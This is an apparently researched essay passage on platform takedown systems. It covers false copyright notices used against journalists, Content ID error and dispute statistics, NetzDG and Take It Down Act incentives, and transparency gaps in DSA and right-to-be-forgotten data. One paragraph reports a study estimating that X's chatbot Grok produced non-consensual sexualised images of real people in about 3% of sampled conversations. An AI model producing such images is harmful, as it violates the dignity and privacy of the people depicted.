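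A second objection is that the researchers may have been biased. Keller grants that many of them were academics or advocates with an interest in protecting speech, and she would like to see data from copyright owners, defamation plaintiffs and others whom unlawful material harms. Urban and colleagues published a detailed reply to their critics in 2017, which Keller found very persuasive, though she used to work on removals at Google and is hardly neutral. Urban and colleagues don't seem hostile to takedowns, since they call the system important but under strain and report that everyone they interviewed, including copyright owners, considered the safe harbour fundamental. Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren found 88% of copyright requests sound, which would be unlikely if they had been looking for reasons to reject them.

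The bigger problem is that a "questionable" request may still be valid. It may raise a real question of fair use, the American rule that allows some unlicensed copying, and a judge might still decide for the copyright owner. The 28% is therefore better read as the share of requests that needed some thought than as the share that would lead to a wrongful removal. This objection applies less to the 4.2%, because a request aimed at the wrong material is wrong regardless of fair use. The 4.2% is also close to the 5% of copyright requests in the Israeli study that were probably unfounded, although the coders used different definitions and the match may be partly luck. Around one in twenty seems a reasonable estimate for clearly bad requests from people who are really trying to enforce a copyright. Applied to the 108 million web search requests in the 2016 study, 4.2% comes to 4.5 million in six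 months.

A French government survey from 2020 asked internet users directly instead of relying on coders. A third had shared other people's audio or video on a platform, and 13% of that group had had an upload blocked. Of those whose uploads were blocked, 58% had challenged the latest block, and 56% of the challenges succeeded. Multiplying the four shares implies that a platform had blocked and later restored an upload for 1.4% of French internet users, or more than 700,000 people. The number of wrongful blocks could be higher, since many people never challenged theirs, or lower, since a platform may restore an upload without deciding that it was lawful.

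None of these studies measured under-removal. Keller writes that data from the people harmed could help complete the picture, and without it the findings above support only limited conclusions. If 5% of a company's removals are wrong, the company might be careless, or it might be sensibly accepting some errors to catch a great deal of piracy. Waugh (2026), in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*, quotes the publishing executive Dominic Young, who complains that copyright owners have to police the entire internet for stolen copies and rarely get any compensation. Researchers would need to sample what platforms leave up, as well as what they take down, to know how often the system fails people like him.

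### Notices as a weapon

Some false notices are deliberate. On 25 March 2026 Press Gazette, a British trade publication about journalism, published an investigation into Clickout Media, a company that had bought news websites and used their reputations to promote online casinos. Within days Google had removed the article from its search results. Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results*, traced the removal to a copyright notice in the Lumen database. The anonymous sender claimed that Press Gazette had copied an article "word for word", and named a 2024 piece in The Verge, a technology site unconnected to the complaint, as the original. Google also removed a follow-up by another publication after a similar notice. It restored the Press Gazette article on 31 March.

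In June, Google removed a second Press Gazette story about Clickout Media after a sender calling itself DRF Corporation claimed that the story came from a Reddit post. The post was about something else. Google restored the story after a few days. Waugh reports that the same sender had filed more than 10,000 requests, and that Press Gazette learned of both removals from search specialists, not from Google. Nobody has established who was behind either notice.

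Comparing The Verge's article with Press Gazette's would have shown in a minute or two that the first claim was false, but Google's reviewers may not have had that long. Waugh cites research that puts their number at 100, for more than a million requests a day. If people read every request, each reviewer would have less than three seconds per request over an eight-hour day. Google told Press Gazette that the vast majority of its copyright removals come from senders with a proven record of valid requests, which would let reviewers concentrate on the others. DRF Corporation's notice still got through. Other sites may accept more false notices, since Google rejects notices more aggressively than most sites, according to Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026).

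Other abusers copy a news article, publish the copy with an earlier date, and then accuse the newspaper of infringement. Someone did this repeatedly in 2023 to Byline Times, a British investigative site, over its reporting on Russia. Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Lumen, found nearly 34,000 notices that appeared to use this trick, according to Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022). People have also forged court orders. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, examined 700 orders that people had submitted to Google over four years and found nearly 200 of them highly suspect, with 80 confirmed forgeries, according to Harvard Law School's *Shine on*.

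The formalities that ended the Oxford test do not seem to deter people like these. Google asks senders to confirm that what they submit is true, but dishonest senders can lie about that too. Courtney Radsch, who studies attacks on the media, told Waugh that she knew of no prosecution for a false notice against a journalist. Sellers on the freelance marketplace Fiverr offer takedowns for as little as €20 per request.

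Deliberate abuse is probably a small share of all notices, since Tewari's 34,000 notices came from an archive of millions. But an error rate can understate the harm, because it counts every link equally and abusers choose their targets. A wrongly removed fraud investigation counts the same as a wrongly removed fan page, though far more people may need to find the investigation. Even a few days' removal can keep a news story from most of its readers, because most of them come early.

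### Do heavier penalties and shorter deadlines make it worse?

In theory, a bigger penalty for leaving unlawful material up should lead companies to remove more lawful material too, and so should a shorter deadline, which leaves less time to check whether a complaint is true. The test notices support this only loosely. Dara blamed the 36-hour limit, together with vague rules, for much of the mechanical compliance in India. But the Dutch providers had no fixed deadline, only a duty to act "expeditiously", and seven out of ten still removed a lawful text, evidently without reading it.

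The German law mentioned earlier, with its 24-hour limit and €50 million fines, looked like a much stronger test. This was the Network Enforcement Act of 2017, known as NetzDG, and it applied to social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. Critics expected mass deletion. Erickson and Kretschmer give the companies' figures for the first half of 2018, which were much lower than expected:

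| Platform | Removal requests | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21.2% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 58,297 | 27.1% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 10.8% |

Together the three platforms removed about 18% of what people reported. They were not deleting everything on request, which counts against the crudest version of the theory. But the figures don't show whether the platforms removed the right items. The reported items could have been only 10% illegal, in which case at least 45% of the removals were mistakes, or 30% illegal, in which case at least 57,000 illegal items stayed up. The gap between Facebook's 1,704 requests and Twitter's 264,818 is also too large to reflect how much illegal speech each platform carried, and probably has more to do with how each one collected complaints.

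The platforms certainly made some mistakes. Keller mentions that Twitter suspended a German satirical magazine for mocking a politician, and that Facebook took down a photograph of a bikini top draped over a road sign for a double speed bump. But two anecdotes cannot establish a trend, and both companies made silly removals before NetzDG existed. Measuring the law's effect would have required judging samples of removals from before and after it took effect, and the six-monthly reports did not contain the material for that comparison.

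India tried the opposite approach when its Supreme Court ruled in *Shreya Singhal* that courts and public authorities should decide which speech is illegal. According to Stanford CIS, platforms remained free to enforce their own terms of service. The ruling should have removed most of the pressure Dara had documented, although nobody seems to have repeated the test. The relief may not last, because an Indian High Court has since rejected a challenge by X (formerly Twitter) to the government's takedown system, reasoning that newer rules were "materially different" from those in *Shreya Singhal*. The Tech Policy Press commentary *How X's Failed Legal Challenge Reshapes Free Speech and State Power* argues that platforms will again remove too much for fear of losing their immunity.

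The newest test of takedown systems is the US Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images, including deepfakes, shared without the consent of the person shown. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image and any identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (Inside Privacy, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter into Effect*). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can seek $53,088 for each violation (FTC, *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now*, 2026). A platform that removes an image is protected from liability even if the image later turns out to be lawful (National Law Review).

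How strongly this pushes platforms towards removal depends on enforcement. Suppose again that a wrongful removal costs the company $10. If it expects to pay the penalty for one in every hundred valid requests it ignores, it saves money by removing anything with more than about a 2% chance of being covered. If it expects to pay for one in a thousand, the threshold is about 16%. So far the FTC has sent warning letters and promised to enforce the law vigorously, and *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, from the campaign group NCOSE, reports the first seizures of web domains under the act.

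A low threshold is easier to defend here than in copyright. An intimate image can spread far in two days and the damage is hard to undo, while a lawful picture removed by mistake can usually go back up. Still, a false request could just as easily target a news photograph or lawful adult material. No public count of removals under the act seems to exist yet, let alone of wrongful ones. When it began enforcement, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act on valid requests or have no process for making them. In September it encouraged victims to use the site when a platform misses the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). These complaints don't cover lawful images that platforms removed, so they will help the agency find under-removal but give it almost no information about over-removal.

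## Are like cases decided alike?

Two companies could make the same number of mistakes, but one might spread them evenly while the other nearly always decided against amateurs or in favour of people with lawyers. Courts try to avoid such uneven treatment by publishing their reasons and following earlier decisions. A platform can also apply the same software to every case. The largest such system is Content ID, which YouTube uses to find copyrighted music and video in users' uploads.

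### From match to claim

A record label, film studio or other approved rights holder gives YouTube a reference file, such as a recording of a song, with details of who owns it and in which countries. YouTube's software turns the file into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the videos people upload. When part of a video matches, the software claims the video for the rights holder. If the match is uncertain, the software puts it in a queue for a person to check, according to YouTube's copyright transparency report for the second half of 2022.

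The rights holder has already chosen whether to block the video, leave it up and collect viewing statistics, or leave it up and take advertising revenue from it. Rights holders took the revenue for more than 90% of claims in 2025, and by the end of 2024 they had earned over $12 billion this way.

The same match can therefore have different results. A label may choose to earn money from a video in one country and block it in another. The result can also depend on the video's format, because YouTube blocks claimed Shorts (its name for short vertical videos) of one to three minutes, whatever the rights holder chose, according to its *Learn about Content ID claims*. A two-minute clip containing a claimed song might be blocked only because the uploader filmed it vertically. YouTube also handles claims about AI imitations of real people, which block the video with no option to share the revenue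 instead, according to *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026).

An uploader who thinks a Content ID claim is wrong can file a dispute, but the rights holder decides it, not YouTube. YouTube says it doesn't decide who owns what because "we are not a court of law". The rights holder has 30 days to drop the claim, reinstate it or send a legal removal request. If it does nothing, the claim lapses. An uploader whose dispute fails can appeal to the same rights holder, which must drop the claim or send a removal request within seven days. If the request is valid, YouTube removes the video and puts a copyright strike on the channel, according to its *Appeal a Content ID claim* page. The ordinary counter-notice procedure then applies.

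### How many claims are wrong?

The 2025 figures come from TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, an article on a news site about copyright and piracy. YouTube processed 2,502,941,368 Content ID claims that year. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of the disputes. The number of claims that uploaders defeated this way was therefore

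12,840,608 × 0.6742 ≈ 8.66 million,

which is 0.35% of all claims, or about one in 290.

This figure leaves out every wrong claim that nobody disputed, so it is not the error rate. It isn't a firm minimum either. YouTube counts a dispute as a win for the uploader if the claimant lets the 30 days run out, and its figures don't separate those cases from claims that the claimant chose to drop. A label facing thousands of disputes, each over a few cents of advertising revenue, might sensibly ignore many of them even if its claims were good.

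The true error rate could be much lower or much higher. If half the successful disputes were against valid claims, and every wronged uploader disputed and won, the rate would be about 0.17%. If all the successful disputes were against wrong claims, but only one wronged uploader in ten disputed, it would be about 3.5%, or 87 million wrong claims a year.

Many wronged uploaders probably do stay quiet. Most claims leave the video up, and someone whose holiday video earns nothing loses little if a label runs advertisements on it. People object far more often when they lose the video. In 2025 uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals that rights holders requested through YouTube's public web form, about 19 times the dispute rate for Content ID. Part of the gap may arise because anyone can use the form, which lets in worse claims.

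Some people also find the process intimidating or unusable. Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We Learn Through Mistakes*, interviewed social media creators whose work was affected by fear of punishment and an inability to use appeals. Most censored themselves before posting. *Facts and Where to Find Them* cites figures from 2013 in which American film studios asked for the removal of 25,235,151 links outside YouTube and received eight counter-notices. Even if only one request in a thousand had been wrong, about 25,000 could have been contested.

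YouTube published a fuller breakdown for the second half of 2023:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 1,016,137,305 |
| Disputes | 4,180,335 |
| Disputes that the uploader won | 2,775,188 |
| Disputes that the uploader lost | 1,405,147 |
| Lost disputes that the uploader appealed | 84,665 |
| All appeals, including those that skipped the dispute stage | 179,008 |
| Appeals that the uploader won | 97,175 |
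| Counter-notices after a removal | 2,996 |

About 94% of the uploaders who lost a dispute did not appeal, although uploaders won 54% of appeals, and 75% in 2025. Those who didn't appeal may have had weaker cases, or they may have had good ones and not wanted to risk a strike. In 2025, 10,698 claims reached the stage where the rights holder had to sue or drop the claim, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit. Courts could therefore rule on at most about 107 of the 2.5 billion claims.

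In *Asserting ownership*, an undated help page, YouTube says it handles automated music claims with 99.7% accuracy, but it doesn't explain how it measured this. The remaining 0.3% is close to the share of claims that uploaders successfully dispute. If YouTube calculated the figure from those disputes, it counted every undisputed claim as correct.

### Testing the system from outside

A better way to find errors is to start from material whose copyright status is already known, as in the earlier tests with false notices. A German music professor named Kaiser did this on a small scale in 2018. He had posted a video with music from a recording first published in 1962, which was in the public domain under German law, and received a claim in less than three minutes. He then opened a test account and uploaded other copyright-free recordings. Music by Bartok, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner all drew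 claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads*.

*Out of Tune*, a conference abstract by Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, describes a much larger test. They uploaded several thousand videos in private mode and found that Content ID had an over-enforcement rate (flagging videos it should have left alone) and an under-enforcement rate (missing videos it should have flagged) of 45% each. They blame the false claims on "copyright trolls", people who claim works they don't own. They also report that the system ignores regional differences in copyright protection, which would explain what happened to Kaiser's first video.

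A 45% error rate can coexist with a dispute rate of half a percent because the two figures measure different things. Suppose people upload 50,000 videos with music that somebody owns and 1,000 with music that nobody owns. If Content ID gets 45% of each group wrong, it makes 27,500 correct claims, misses 22,500 videos it should have claimed, and makes 450 false claims. Only 1.6% of its claims are false, even though it has flagged nearly half the videos with music that nobody owns.

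An average over all claims is therefore a poor measure of how the system treats people who perform old music. The exact figures from *Out of Tune* are uncertain because the abstract doesn't show how the researchers chose their videos, and a sample with more obscure recordings could produce more errors. But Kaiser's experience supports the same conclusion.

Human claimants may not do better. In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of the Content ID claims that rights holders made manually and 0.54% of the automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. But people probably make manual claims mostly where the software has found no match, and those cases are likely to be harder.

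### Which parodies survive

Software that applied the same test to every video would still produce uneven results if rights holders enforced their rights unevenly. *How much do we know about notice-and-takedown* (Kretschmer and Erickson, 2018) followed 1,834 YouTube parodies of 343 songs from the 2011 British charts. Between January 2012 and December 2016, 32.9% of the parodies were removed for copyright reasons. Rarely did every parody of a song disappear. Rights holders seemed to pick some and leave others, and they were still removing videos long after the songs had left the charts.

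Parodies with more views and more professional production were less likely to disappear, as were those with a clear satirical target. The most derogatory parodies were no more likely to disappear than the rest. When Britain was considering the copyright exception for parody that it introduced in 2014, some rights holders argued that popular parodies might replace the originals and that parodies could damage an artist's integrity. If those worries had driven the removals, the most popular and most insulting parodies should have gone first.

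The genre of the original song also mattered. Parodies of pop and hip hop songs disappeared more often, and parodies of rock songs least often. Whether the song came from a major or an independent label made no difference. *This Video is Unavailable* (Erickson and Kretschmer, 2018), the full paper, adds that the original song's commercial popularity made no systematic difference either. Publishers of American musicians tolerated parodies more than European publishers did, perhaps because they were used to fair use.

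None of this proves that any particular removal was wrong. A copyright owner may object to one infringing video and ignore another, and a video with no discernible joke has a weaker claim to be a parody. But it's hard to see why the law should give a parody of a rock song better odds than a parody of a hip hop song. Kretschmer and Erickson call the pattern arbitrary and say they don't know exactly why it occurs. A perfect reviewer could have rejected the complaints about lawful parodies but could not have evened out the treatment of infringing ones, because a reviewer sees only the videos that a rights holder has chosen to complain about.

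### One kind of image, two reporting forms

An experiment on X, where the platform itself made the decisions, found a much starker difference. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-generated nude images on the site. They reported 25 as copyright infringements and 25 as violations of X's own ban on non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group and, in the three weeks that the researchers watched, none of the others (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, 2024, a short notice about the study).

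Luck can't explain this result. If the form had made no difference, the chance that all 25 removals would fall in the copyright group would be about one in 126 trillion. But the sample is too small to show that nudity reports never worked, because a true removal rate of 11% would still produce 25 failures in a row about one time in twenty.

The removal threshold explains the gap fairly well. A platform that ignores a valid copyright notice risks paying damages, while X's nudity policy in 2024 was a promise to its own users that it could break at fairly little expense. The harm to the person in the picture was the same in both groups. The copyright notices may even have been legally weaker, since American copyright generally doesn't protect images made entirely by AI.

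Real victims of sexual deepfakes often cannot use the faster route, because access to it depends, oddly, on who took the original photograph. Copyright normally belongs to the photographer, so a person may have a claim if someone altered their selfie but usually not if someone altered a picture that a friend took.

The Take It Down Act's penalties should have narrowed the gap, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since platforms' duties under the act began. The number of people affected may well have grown, because X now has a tool that makes such images. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) studies about 50,000 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which X's chatbot, Grok, generated an image, and estimates that about 3% produced a sexualised image of a real person without their consent. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the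 targets, and they are presumably less likely than celebrities to have a lawyer who knows which form to use.

### Different platforms, different answers

The experiment on X compared two routes within one company. The largest source for comparisons between companies is the European Union's public database, where platforms file the statements of reasons that the Digital Services Act requires. Each entry covers one decision and records, among other things, whether the platform considered the material illegal or only against its own rules, what action it took, and how far it automated the decision, according to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023).

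*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed all 353 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days. The platforms differed markedly in the kinds of content they acted on, the restrictions they used, how quickly they acted and how much they automated. X's data was the least consistent, both internally and with its own transparency reports.

The platforms probably treat the same post differently, but we can't conclude that from the database. People post different things on LinkedIn and TikTok, and each company has its own rules. The database doesn't include the posts, so nobody can use it to compare decisions about similar ones. The differences between countries in Google's delisting rates are hard to interpret for a similar reason.

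Some of the variation also comes from how companies fill in the database. According to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but no fully automated decisions in the database. A researcher who relied on the database alone would have concluded that people were involved in every decision.

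The old Dutch test with the Multatuli text is much smaller but is better evidence on this question, because all ten providers received a complaint about the same page and reacted differently. Researchers could repeat it today by posting identical borderline material on several platforms and reporting it in the same words. This would raise the same ethical objections as the earlier tests, and more serious ones if the material were hateful or violent.

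### Why the answers differ

Sometimes the rule itself is vague. Two careful reviewers with all the facts can disagree about whether a video makes fair use of a song, and a fingerprint can't settle the question because it shows only that the song is there. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) argues that automatic filters cannot yet meaningfully account for copyright exceptions, so the number of false matches is probably higher than the published figures suggest. Platforms' own rules have the same weakness, and *Facts and Where to Find Them* describes the results of applying them as often erratic. Clearer rules would help, though they might leave less room for good judgment in unusual cases.

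In other cases the rule is clear but the information is wrong. YouTube gives the example of a news channel that supplied a reference file containing public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover. Content ID then made claims against other channels that had used the footage, including NASA's own. Any lawyer could easily have resolved the case, but the software relied on the reference file, which wrongly included the footage as the news channel's property.

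The folk singer Murphy Campbell had a similar problem in March 2026. Someone using the name "Murphy Rider" uploaded videos through Vydia, a music distributor with access to Content ID, and used them to claim several of her YouTube performances. YouTube told her that she was sharing revenue with the "copyright owners" of the music in one of the performances. The songs were in the public domain, and any rights in her own recordings should have been hers. According to Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026), Vydia later released the claims and banned the user.

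Vydia's founder said that only 0.02% of its more than six million claims had proved invalid, which would be about 1,200. Like YouTube's count, this one misses invalid claims that never came to light. He also suggested that the impostor had exploited the absence of Campbell's recordings from the databases distributors use to recognise existing songs.

Her absence from those databases points to unequal access, a separate problem from bad data. Only 7,626 rights holders had access to Content ID in 2025. The 4,454 who used it made 99.48% of all copyright claims and removal requests on YouTube, while 295,531 others relied on the web form. Smaller musicians can use Content ID through a distributor, but they have to know about it and sign up. Bechtold and colleagues found that major labels used the system more effectively than independent ones, and they attribute the imbalance mainly to YouTube's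 access policies rather than its matching technology.

YouTube says it restricts Content ID because open tools attract abuse, which is a reasonable defence. In 2025 its reviewers judged more than 6% of removal requests from the web form to be likely false claims of ownership, over ten times the rate for its other removal tools. A false request through the form affects one or a handful of videos, while a bad reference file can affect thousands. Opening Content ID to everyone would help independent musicians protect their work, but also help people like "Murphy Rider". Still, the restriction does less to keep impostors out than one might expect from the figure of 7,626, because an approved distributor can make claims for customers YouTube has never vetted.

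Access to a remedy is unequal as well. In October 2026 a year-old company called Media Nov Records claimed Samantha Shokin's recording of "Bre Petrunko", a nineteenth-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. YouTube removed her video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both her appeals. Media Nov ignored her, but it dropped the claim within minutes of an email from the news site 404 Media, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) describes public complaints by creators about their own cases as one of the main ways they challenge the imbalance of power. Creators with large audiences presumably have more success with such complaints.

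Checking ownership more carefully before a reference file goes live would have helped both Campbell and the news channels, without opening the system to more claimants. But YouTube has little financial reason to pay for more careful checks. When a false claim diverts advertising revenue, the uploader bears the loss, and YouTube presumably keeps its own share whoever gets the rest. Few uploaders are likely to leave in protest, because YouTube is "the only game in town", according to EFF, an American digital rights group.

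## What can outsiders see of the decisions?

Companies might check complaints more carefully if outsiders could catch their mistakes. To judge whether a company decided a case correctly, an outsider needs to know what the material was, which rule the company applied and why. Companies mostly publish totals, which contain almost none of this information.

Suppose two companies each receive 1,000 complaints, half of them justified, and each removes 500 items. One removes the 500 that broke the rules, and the other removes the 500 that didn't. Both would publish the same figures, even though the first decided every case correctly and the second decided every case wrongly. Real companies fall somewhere in between, and outsiders can't tell where from the totals.

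### Four kinds of disclosure

Besides the totals, outsiders can read complaints in the Lumen archive and statements of reasons in the EU's public database. Researchers can also ask for data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which applies to the largest platforms and search engines.

| Source | The material | The rule | The reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company totals | No | Broad categories at most | No |
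| Lumen | A link and the sender's description | The law the sender relied on | The sender's, not the company's |
| EU database | No | Yes, often in general terms | Brief |
| Researcher access | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

Lumen began in 2002, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines. Lumen is especially useful because it shows readers the complaint itself. When Google drops a page from its search results over copyright, the page usually stays online, so anyone can compare it with the complaint. Such a comparison exposed the false complaint about Press Gazette's casino investigation.

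A notice, though, records what the sender alleged but not why the company believed it. If the host has deleted the material, a researcher who follows the link finds nothing. Companies also contribute notices voluntarily, and when a company's own software initiates a removal, there is no notice to archive.

### The figures Google did not mean to publish

Delistings are harder to examine. In May 2015, a year after the Google Spain judgment, 80 academics from 57 universities published an open letter asking Google for more data. Google had received over 250,000 requests by then and had explained its reasoning in only about 40. The academics wanted totals, without names or links, showing what kinds of information Google typically delisted or kept, in what proportions and in which countries.

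Ellen Goodman, who organised the letter with Julia Powles, explained on the site of the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law why the limited data available was not enough. Forget.me, a service that files delisting requests for people, had reported that Google's most common reason for refusing, accounting for 26% of refusals, was that the information concerned the person's professional activity. But without knowing how many such requests Google had granted, nobody could say whether it usually refused them.

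Martin Husovec, an academic based in the Netherlands who signed the letter, argued in The New York Times' *Europe Tried to Rein In Google. It Backfired* (2016) that governments doing this job would have to publish data. The British regulator's record partly supports this. A freedom-of-information request, which Google is not subject to, revealed that the regulator had two unresolved disagreements with the company in late 2023.

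Sylvia Tippmann, a journalist with a background in bioinformatics, had already found some of the missing figures before the letter appeared. She wanted to chart the country totals in Google's transparency report and found that the page's source code contained more detail than the page displayed. According to Online Journalism Blog's *How one journalist found hidden code in a Google report* (2015), the code sorted requests into categories such as "political", "public figure" and "serious crime", and recorded whether Google had granted, refused or not yet decided them. The Guardian and the German newsroom Correct!v published the data that July.

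The Benton Institute's *Google accidentally reveals data on 'right to be forgotten' requests* reports that the data covered nearly 220,000 requests, more than three quarters of all those made by then, and that over 95% came from ordinary members of the public. According to CIO's *Most Google de-listing requests are from everyday folk, leaked data shows*, Google had granted nearly half of the requests about private matters and less than a quarter of those tied to political and public figures. Davidson (2015), in *This is the group that most wants to be forgotten by Google*, puts the approval rate for everyone except ordinary citizens at under 1%. The two accounts roughly agree if the 1% is a share of all requests, since a quarter of the 5% that didn't come from ordinary citizens would be 1.25% of the total.

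The 95% figure suggests that criminals and politicians aren't the main users of the right. But an ordinary person can still ask Google to hide something the public ought to know. In Google's later, more detailed data, about 17% of the requested links led to pages about the requester's crimes or professional wrongdoing, including acquittals. Outsiders can't tell from the leaked categories whether Google was right to grant half of the private requests.

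Google dismissed the leaked figures as an abandoned test, but its reviewers began labelling every link in January 2016. Google's *Updating our "right to be forgotten" Transparency Report* describes how the company later added the results to its transparency report. The report then showed who had made the requests, what the pages contained, what kinds of site they were on and how often Google delisted each kind of content. This gave the academics most of what they had asked for.

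It still didn't let anyone check a decision, because Google didn't disclose the links or its reasons. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that being unable to publish even a sample of labelled links creates "a fundamental tension with standards for reproducible science". An outsider can't open one of the crime pages to check whether the reviewer labelled it correctly, let alone whether the decision was a good one.

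### When telling the publisher breaks the law

Google has good reason for this caution, because a public list of delisted pages would lead readers straight to what people had asked it to hide. Some regulators have penalised Google even for telling publishers that their pages had been delisted.

Google's notices to site owners gave the address of the delisted page but not the name for which it had been removed from search results. From September 2015, Google also used the notices to invite owners to send information that might justify reviewing the decision. The Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) fined Google €150,000 for the notices in 2016. It feared that publishers could move a page to a new address or compile lists of delisted pages, according to WILMap, a Stanford database of internet liability law.

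Google replied that it had sent 42,808 notices, only to registered site owners, and knew of no owner who had used one maliciously. This is fairly weak evidence, because Google might not learn that a page had moved unless the person who first complained did so again. Google had at least stopped notifying malicious sources in early 2015, according to the Information Law and Policy Centre's *Communicating responsibilities* (2017).

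In *SAN 1801/2019* (2019), Spain's National Court (the Audiencia Nacional) annulled the fine without settling whether the notices were lawful. The judges objected that the agency had used a penalty case to lay down a general policy. In its findings of fact, the agency mostly copied out Google's forms and notices and never mentioned the three people who had complained. The judges also saw reasonable doubts about the law, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sometimes requires a company to tell others that a person wants links to their data erased. They added that a notice might help the person, who would usually prefer that the page itself be removed. Their example was a website that had published a court judgment naming a victim of gender-based violence.

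Google fared worse in Sweden, where the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection fined it 75 million kronor (about €7 million) in March 2020, partly for mishandling two delistings the authority had ordered and partly for its notices to site owners. The authority said the notices revealed who had made the request, and that an owner who republished the page elsewhere could put the right "out of effect". The notices quoted in the Spanish judgment don't name anyone, but an owner could often guess from the page who had made the request.

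In November 2020, a Stockholm court upheld the 50 million kronor fine for the notices and cut the other 25 million to 2 million (Edvardsen, *Swedish court rejects Google's appeal in RTBF case*). An appeal court then ordered Google to pay 50 million in total (Lexology, *Swedish court upholds Google fine*). The Supreme Administrative Court refused to hear a further appeal in December 2022 (Digital Policy Alert, *Rejected Supreme Administrative Court appeal in IMY case against Google*). That made the fine final (MLex, *Google's Swedish GDPR fine becomes final after appeal fails at top court*, 2022), but the court itself never ruled on the notices.

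Google argued before a court in Stockholm that the notices let site owners challenge mistaken or fraudulent delistings. The court found this hard to understand, since Google sent the notices only after it had removed the result. But Google can restore a result, as it did with the 150 links that a convicted fraudster got delisted using forged documents.

The court's reasoning was stronger when it compared what each side stood to lose. The publisher loses fairly little from a delisting, while a notice might completely undo the person's protection. But the court reasoned that Google had already balanced these interests when it granted the request, and a notice was one of the few ways to check whether it had done so properly. European regulators did accept that a search engine that needed more information could contact the publisher before deciding. That would catch some false requests, but only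 where the reviewer already had doubts.

### Privacy requests in a public archive

The AEPD (2022) later imposed a much larger fine because Google had been sending people's removal requests to the Lumen archive, including their names, email addresses, reasons and the links they wanted removed. Lumen then published the requests on its public website, according to Clifford Chance's *Spanish data protection agency imposes 10 million euro fine* (2022). Asking Google to hide a page could therefore create another page about the request.

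Half of the €10 million fine was for sending the data without a legal basis, and half was for obstructing the right to erasure. Only one of Google's removal forms expressly mentioned data protection law, so Google might judge a privacy request under its own policies if the person picked the wrong option. The agency rejected Google's argument that contributing to Lumen aided transparency and accountability, according to DAC Beachcroft's *Spanish DPA issues its highest fine to date*. The agency told Google to delete the data it had shared and to urge Lumen to do the same. Google could appeal to the National Court, but no ruling on the fine seems to be public.

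This is a much smaller problem for most copyright notices, where the sender is often a company asserting a commercial right. Removing the sender's name and email address would also protect many individuals, but it wouldn't help much with delisting, because a link to a news story about one person's conviction still identifies that person.

### The EU's database of reasons

The EU's public database of statements of reasons should give outsiders a better view. In each statement, the platform must say where and for how long a restriction applies and whether it acted on a complaint, according to *Automated Transparency* (2024). It must also identify the law or term of service it relied on and explain why the material broke it. A platform that doesn't submit its statements risks an investigation and penalties.

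However, statements in the database must not contain personal data, and the database leaves out the material itself. A reader might learn that a platform removed a video under its hate speech rules, but couldn't watch the video to check whether it contained hate speech.

*Record Sufficiency* (2026) sets out ten questions about what a record should preserve when an organisation acts on an unsettled claim. The author used a language model to apply them to 25 real statements, one per platform, and checked the results. In their statements, only five platforms expressly said that the material was not illegal. The rest either treated it as illegal or left the point open, which makes it harder to tell how much lawful speech platforms remove under their own rules. The sample is tiny, and the author didn't examine the versions that platforms sent to users, which may have been more informative.

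Studies of the whole database describe similar gaps. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) finds that platforms formally comply but omit many optional details that would help readers. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) cites research in which TikTok reported nearly 350 times as many actions per user as X, with no corresponding difference in how detailed its reasons were. TikTok may police its users far more heavily, or X may have reported only some of its actions, and outsiders can't tell which from the numbers alone.

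The law is partly to blame for vague statements. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* cites two studies that trace the problem to evaluative terms the act never defines. For instance, the act requires "clear and specific" reasons, but platforms have to guess how specific.

Contradictions between the database and the companies' own reports are more worrying than omissions. The mismatch over automation at Facebook and Instagram also appeared at X, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*. Some of these contradictions may be innocent, since the same study says that the database's structure doesn't meet platforms' reporting needs and that many platforms don't explain how they compile their own statistics. But a reader who finds two incompatible figures can't tell which is right, and *The DSA Transparency Database* questions whether such self-reported data is reliable.

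The EU has since introduced common reporting rules to make the figures comparable. In May, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) noted that there was still no evidence on how well platforms had complied with them. In October, *Towards More Granular Reasoning* cited a study that found platforms still followed different procedures and recommended making more of the optional fields compulsory. As a workaround, the paper also uses language models to match the database's categories to clauses in each platform's terms. This could help show which rule a platform applied, but not whether the post broke it.

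### Researcher access and enforcement

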